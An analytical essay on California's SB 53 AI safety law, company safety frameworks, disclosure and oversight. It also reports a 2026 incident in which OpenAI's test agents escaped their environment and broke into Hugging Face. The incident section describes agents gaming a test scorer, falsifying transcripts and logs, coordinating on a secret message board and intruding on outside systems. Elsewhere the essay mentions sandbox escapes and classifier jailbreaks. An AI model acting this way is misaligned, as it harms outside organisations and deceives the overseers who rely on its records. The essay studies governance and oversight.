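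Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This answers much of xAI's objection to California's training data law. But SB 53 doesn't name anyone to check whether a redaction was justified, so readers have to trust the company unless the attorney general obtains the unredacted version.

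The law also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

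### Companies write the rules that bind them

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework has to cover ten topics, including which capabilities would be dangerous, which safeguards apply to them, how the company uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights from theft and how it manages risks from internal use. The law requires the company to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum level of safety. One developer could promise to hold back any model that gives novices useful help with a biological weapon, while another could promise only to consider doing so. The first would then have to comply with a much stricter commitment than the second.

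Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn companies' voluntary commitments into public accountability. One advantage of this approach is that legislators don't have to write technical rules. Another is that a company can't easily claim it is impossible to follow rules it wrote itself. The public also gets a document to compare with the company's later conduct, which most of the voluntary disclosures covered by the transparency index did not provide.

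The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A violation can be a missing document or incident report, a materially false or misleading statement, or a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for OpenAI. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog group that finds a breach can complain to the state or the press but can't take the company to court under SB 53.

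Making a company follow its own rules also gives it a reason to write weak or vague ones, since an imprecise promise usually can't be broken. Voluntary frameworks had this problem too, because breaking a promise is embarrassing, but under SB 53 a company also risks a fine and a lawsuit.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treats it as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the "Critical" rating that Astra later received. It was the first model OpenAI launched with a "High" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

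The rating led OpenAI to add safeguards against misuse. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. These measures target malicious users and would do little to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

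OpenAI's framework has separate safeguards for misbehaviour by the model itself. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported. OpenAI did not reply that it had applied them. It argued that its framework had not required them for this model. The system card states that they are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The two readings are:

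- **Midas Project:** a High cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards.
- **OpenAI:** the safeguards are required only if the model has both a High cyber rating and long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that is good at hacking but soon loses track of what it is doing has less opportunity to cause trouble on its own. But OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. It therefore published the narrower interpretation alongside the first model exempted by it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous. He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

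Even if OpenAI reads the wording correctly, its defense still depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. A proxy evaluation measures something related to an ability that the tester can't measure directly. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

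The benchmark argument is weaker than it sounds, since even the best model in the world may fall short of a fixed standard. OpenAI's own description of the model is a bigger problem for the company. In the system card's introduction, OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". OpenAI may mean tasks that last hours, and use long-range autonomy to mean something much longer, but then it needed to define the boundary between the two.

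OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It added cybersecurity safeguards without definitive evidence that the model was High in that area, but did not add the corresponding safeguards for autonomy, for which it lacked a definitive test. Clearly negative proxy results could justify this difference, but outsiders would need to see more than OpenAI's summary of those results to judge.

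Calling the wording ambiguous may help OpenAI less in court than in the press. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. So if OpenAI wrongly but honestly claimed to be complying, it might escape a penalty for the claim and still face one for the missing safeguards. A judge would first have to decide what the framework meant, and the law has no rule for interpreting one. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A framework isn't a contract, but the same reasoning would be attractive here because companies could otherwise escape their commitments by wording them ambiguously.

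### What publication contributed

The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the system card. Outsiders learned from the framework that a High rating might require special safeguards, and from the system card that OpenAI had given the model that rating and how it interpreted the rule. They noticed the discrepancy within days of the release.

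SB 53 is only partly responsible for this. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so a watchdog could probably have made the same comparison a year earlier. But because of SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in 2026 of breaking the law rather than only a promise.

A regulator who received both documents in confidence could also have found the discrepancy, but SB 53 doesn't require any agency to compare each system card with the company's framework. The Office of Emergency Services has to review developers' incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. Publication let a small outside group do the routine checking that no official had been assigned to do. This gives some support to reading (a), that no governance works without publication, but only because California had not set up an alternative, such as an agency with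 a few specialists who could do the same checking.

But publication did not settle the dispute, because only someone with authority can decide what the wording means, and the evidence about autonomy is mostly inside OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. By his summary, a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it, and can change it as needed. Publication alone is not enough if nobody can establish in public whether a company met a standard that low. The case therefore counts against reading (d), but doesn't quite refute it, because the results OpenAI relied on were not fully public.

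### What the attorney general has done since

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The office may have looked into the allegation and dropped it for good reasons. If so, other developers don't know those reasons or how strictly California will read their own frameworks.

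Attorney General Rob Bonta has since pursued OpenAI over a different matter, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous.

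The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. Both cited laws are much older than SB 53, and neither requires anyone to publish a framework. They are also easier to use here in one respect, because the state doesn't have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

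The complaint nevertheless resembles the Midas Project's allegation in part, because it accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. The second accusation depends on OpenAI's public assurances about those safeguards, so a company's published promises can be used against it even without a law like SB 53. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

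The lawsuit also gives some evidence about confidential reporting. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. If the state's account is right, its legal power to request information privately got it little more than what was already public. That would be a problem for reading (c), which holds that other arrangements can replace publication, though a court order may still produce the missing documents.

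### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In the same month, Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

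One argument for the exception is that a careful company that pauses while less careful ones continue may lose influence without making anyone safer. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to skip precautions and a promise to pause matters most. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had a significant lead, since the models they would need to compare may not have been released.

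The change was easy to see because the policy was public. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back on pause commitments" and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It also praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and its transparency as "industry-leading", which suggests that a company can be among the most open about its safety rules and still loosen them.

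Disclosure did not prevent the change, and SB 53 would not have either. A large developer may change its framework at any time without approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good. Although the law can penalise a company for breaking its promise to pause, the company can avoid that penalty by withdrawing the promise first.

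Of the two cases from February, Anthropic's weaker pledge is the better evidence against (d). The pledge was fully public, and critics understood it. The Future of Life Institute was still asking for the old pledge five months later. Publication gave critics something precise to object to, but they had no power over Anthropic, and its new policy broke no state rule.

Judging by the change itself, Anthropic seems to have rewritten its framework because of competition rather than SB 53. Other leading developers have weakened their commitments too. Still, the rewrite came less than two months after companies became legally bound by their frameworks, which fits the worry that such a law encourages weaker promises. That worry will be harder to dismiss if more companies cut precise promises from their frameworks over the next few years.

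### Who verifies compliance

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation identified its main weakness. SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute went much as the group had predicted. A watchdog made the allegation, a magazine reported it, and the state has not said publicly who was right.

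The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, is more favourable. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as part of an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law does trust companies in this way, but the description is generous about the state's power to verify, at least so far. SB 53 lets the state read companies' reports and sue, but it doesn't provide for inspections, and the legislature removed the audits. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, though his experience with OpenAI suggests that this is slow and confrontational.

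Singer and colleagues partly concede this. They write that California needs to go beyond SB 53, strengthen its system for evaluating models, and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The gap in incident reporting is already visible. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Singer and colleagues also warn that AI systems may come to do all the work of improving AI, which could make capabilities rise very fast. A framework that a company reviews once a year, as SB 53 requires, might then be out of date for most of the year.

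Some of the contributors to the Carnegie report now work for organisations it affects. One writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. They did the work before moving, and it helps that they went to both the state and the developers. The moves also show that few people have the expertise to verify developers' claims, and that the state has to compete with developers to hire them.

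OpenAI has also called for a stronger law. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger measures to stop models from bypassing a developer's own security. The proposal would require developers to take safety measures, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to describe what they do. OpenAI made the request after the attack on Hugging Face, so it had an interest in appearing responsible, but the proposal would also bind OpenAI.

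Other states have largely copied California's approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists laws or bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Illinois has gone further by adding audits. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

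SB 53 has no registration requirement. A register would give the state a list of the companies that accept they are covered, so it could notice if one of them published nothing. New York City has no such list for its hiring law. But registration would not have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. Everyone involved knew that the law covered OpenAI and had read OpenAI's documents. They needed someone to decide what the framework required and check whether OpenAI had done it.

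## The Hugging Face incident and the order in which facts came out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The facts came out over six weeks, from Hugging Face, OpenAI, journalists and outside researchers, whereas both sides in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had OpenAI's documents from the start. For about a week, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

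### Who learned what from whom

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders without OpenAI's help.

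Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that autonomous AI agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used. It also warned other defenders that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead.

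| Date | Who | What they disclosed, asked or found |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, to the public | AI agents broke in, but nobody knows whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI, to Hugging Face | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI, internally | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI, internally | Finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
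| 21 July | OpenAI, to the public | Admits responsibility and gives a preliminary account |
| 28 July | OpenAI, to the public | The agents also got into four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face, to the public | Publishes a technical report with code and evidence from its systems |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general, to OpenAI | Ask it to keep its records and stop such tests |
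| 5 August | OpenAI staff, to a security conference | The agents used a secret message board, and the trouble began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, to the public | Publish two reports, one by OpenAI and one by the outside researchers |

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Three days later, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed the activity for a week. A month later, OpenAI confirmed the delay in its own report and conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

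Outsiders can check Hugging Face's report more easily than OpenAI's. OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all text and omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, readers can't judge whether the wording of the task encouraged the behaviour.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

OpenAI asked METR, the third-party evaluator, and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's summary of the terms, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chain of thought, and arranged conversations with staff. The team identified about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 that joined the attack.

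This was far more than METR received in its earlier review of four companies. But OpenAI restricted the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The investigators concentrated on the last week of that period and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

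The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. A court or regulator would probably care more about the second question. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. METR also sees some value in narrower investigations that establish basic facts quickly.

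The narrow investigation did correct one important claim, OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. This is worse for anyone who relies on tests, because the scorer was supposed to catch cheating.

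By then, the attorneys general had repeated the earlier explanation in their letter. They couldn't have known better, since only OpenAI had the transcripts containing the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for letting in people who could contradict it, but it also chose which questions they could ask.

### Incidents without a victim's announcement

On 20 July, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this as a separate incident.

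Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these tests and nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta also disclosed an incident that summer. OpenAI's example may have prompted the other two companies to search their records or to publish what they already knew, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

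In another incident, autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident when Reuters linked the agents to the company in September.

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack one day after finding out that it was responsible, which is impressively fast. But Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack and was investigating it with outside specialists, so staying silent would have been very risky for OpenAI. It apparently faced no such pressure over the German website. The two incidents suggest that a company's willingness to disclose an incident depends partly on whether someone else is likely to disclose it first.

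This also makes it hard to compare companies' safety records. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other companies may have had no such incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have kept quiet.

### Whether California's law required a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The definition of such an incident has four clauses in the text that AGORA reproduces.

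| What counts as a critical safety incident | The facts in July |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No known theft of such weights and no known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The known harm is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
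| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's whistleblower section has a slightly broader definition, which FindLaw reproduces. Its first clause also counts property damage, but only if someone has interfered with a model's weights, so it would not have covered the attack either.

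The fourth clause concerns deception, and there is good evidence of it. METR and Redwood found that the agents altered transcripts and tampered with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, not the company's controls or monitoring. But a developer uses logs to find out what its agents have done, so falsifying them seems close to what the clause describes.

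The law excludes deception only when the test was designed to elicit it, which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion would not cover an agent that falsified its logs during the test.

Whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is the harder question, and a court could reasonably decide it either way. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the dangers listed in SB 53, and OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented. But the agents were pursuing a test score and caused far less damage than the law is meant to prevent.

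A report was therefore not clearly required, and Snow's conclusion is defensible. But he stated it 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings on the altered logs. His office has since told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle how the fourth clause applies.

In a press release on an earlier version of the bill, the California State Senate gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Most people would say the July attack was both. The final definition excludes most such events until someone is hurt, which is late for a system meant to give early warning.

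Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information about the July incident. If SB 53's 15-day deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more than that. The reporting requirement would matter more for incidents like the one in May, which OpenAI did not make public.

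### Which responses depended on published facts

Some of the most useful repairs did not depend on public disclosure. Hugging Face had closed the flaws and replaced stolen credentials before it announced anything. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved in the attack. It also privately told a software maker about the flaw that had let its agents reach the internet, and began notifying the owners of the other affected accounts.

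Publication may still have helped OpenAI find out what its agents had done. Hugging Face could not warn the company privately, because it didn't know whose model was responsible. Its public announcement reached OpenAI, which got in touch the next day. OpenAI's account suggests that the monitoring alert on 19 July led to the discovery, so it might have found out without the announcement. But a public report can reach the people who need it even when the victim of an anonymous attack can't know whom to warn privately.

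The 15 attorneys general based the account in their letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), on "public reporting", with links to news stories, Hugging Face's technical report and OpenAI's own post. They listed 11 kinds of material for OpenAI to preserve, demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out complex attacks. A confidential report to California would not normally have reached any of them, because none of the 15 represents California.

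Legislators also relied on publicity. California lawmakers questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, according to the Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported.

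US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local had found that members of Congress were getting little from their demands for records. At the end of September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. However, Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, the commission didn't need that disclosure to start investigating.

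OpenAI might have paused its training even without publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company was worried about Astra's cyber capabilities at the time, but it had also heard from the attorneys general and California's legislators before it announced the pause on 18 August. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed to the decision.

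California has gone furthest, where the attorney general has sued OpenAI in a case that is still undecided. He began investigating after the attack became public, and the state probably wouldn't have known to ask about it otherwise, because it reads SB 53 as not requiring OpenAI to report the attack.

The case does not refute reading (a), that no governance works without publication. OpenAI made the private repairs itself, and nobody with power over the company is known to have forced them before the facts were public. The inquiries show how much officials depend on publication when no law requires a company to tell them what happened.

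### Whether publicity punishes the company that reports

Companies might disclose less if being honest gets them sued while competitors who stay quiet avoid lawsuits. The attorneys general's letter gives this worry some support. On 28 July, OpenAI added to its post that its models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. Six days later, the attorneys general quoted that passage in their list of material to preserve, so the added detail had given investigators another subject to pursue.

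The attorneys general were mainly responding to the attack, which Hugging Face had made public before OpenAI did. They also thought OpenAI had disclosed too little. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird accused the company of downplaying the breach and being vague in its public response. A fuller account might have reduced the suspicion, although it would also have given investigators more information.

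Disclosure can benefit a company too. The Next Web summarises the journalist Pranav Dixit's cynical reading that OpenAI gets to call its unreleased models frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. A disclosure duty that applied to every developer would give developers less reason to stay silent, but a company that barely monitors its agents would still have less to report than a careful one. The monitoring duty that OpenAI later asked California to adopt would partly address this.

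### The aviation model

Aviation addresses the fear of punishment with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

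Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can now report such mistakes to NASA, which can't fine them or suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

The system keeps names confidential but makes the lessons public, and airlines would learn much less if only the regulator saw the reports. So it is only partly an alternative to transparency, and it supports reading (c), that other arrangements can replace publication, less than it first appears to.

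A similar system for AI would have been useful in spring 2026. Anthropic's models were breaching outside organisations in tests that went back to April, and OpenAI's agents hijacked the German website in May. An early report from either company might have prompted the other to check its test environments before July. Developers could also have shared practical lessons sooner, such as OpenAI's later finding that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time for tasks that might be impossible. The hardest 22 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

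The comparison with pilots has limits because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. Unlike a pilot, a company also fears consequences such as losing customers or being sued by the victim, which a regulator's promise not to punish it would not prevent. Protecting individual engineers might work better, since they could report a warning sign even if their managers preferred to wait.

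The July attack would be poorly suited to blame-free treatment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably count as a crime under US computer fraud law. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but aviation's blame-free protection does not cover accidents either. It would make sense to let developers report near misses anonymously but require them to identify themselves once an agent has entered someone else's systems. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had taken its credentials, and it could not have learned that from an anonymous report published months later.

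## Oversight without publication in Europe and inside the laboratories

The state officials who pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack depended largely on what companies and journalists had published. Under confidential reporting, a regulator or evaluator would have received the facts directly and could have acted without informing the public. Confidential reporting is the strongest alternative to public disclosure because it avoids most objections about security and trade secrets. The European Union relies on it heavily in its rules for the most capable models, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies.

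### What the EU's AI Office learns

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general models pose systemic risk. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and most leading developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their safety frameworks and a report on each such model. The report covers the developer's risk assessments, tests and safeguards, as well as the model's uses, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues quote this passage because it extends to internal deployment, but they point out that neither the code nor California's SB 53 specifies what a developer has to disclose about internal use.

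The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

The code is stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. It gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody was hurt. California decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold, but the code arguably covers such an attack. The deadline would have been 25 July, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

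The Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a misleading answer to a request. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The power to test matters at least as much as the fines, and SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

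These powers are only about four months old, too new to judge by their results. They will also be hard to judge later, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests or the replies. If a developer repairs a fault after a private request, outsiders may never hear about it, so they could be unable to tell whether the Commission is using its powers effectively or not using them at all.

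### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes him as wanting them to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

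The companies apparently wanted more control than these promises suggested. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

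Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. The highest level, which only METR has, adds access close to an employee's.

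OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before, sets out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
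| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other three assessors' work at OpenAI. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

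He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee with a complaint about OpenAI may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

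Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This sensibly guards against office rumours, but it lets OpenAI block a true statement that Apollo can't otherwise prove. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. Readers then know that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds.

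Private access has already led companies to fix some flaws. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI let the UK and US government institutes test unpublished versions of their classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. This counts against reading (a), that no governance works without publication, since the fixes did not depend on the public knowing about the flaws. But the institutes tested under voluntary agreements, so this isn't quite a case of someone with power making a company change what it does.

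### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies have given it access and tokens. It depends on donors, and its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026.

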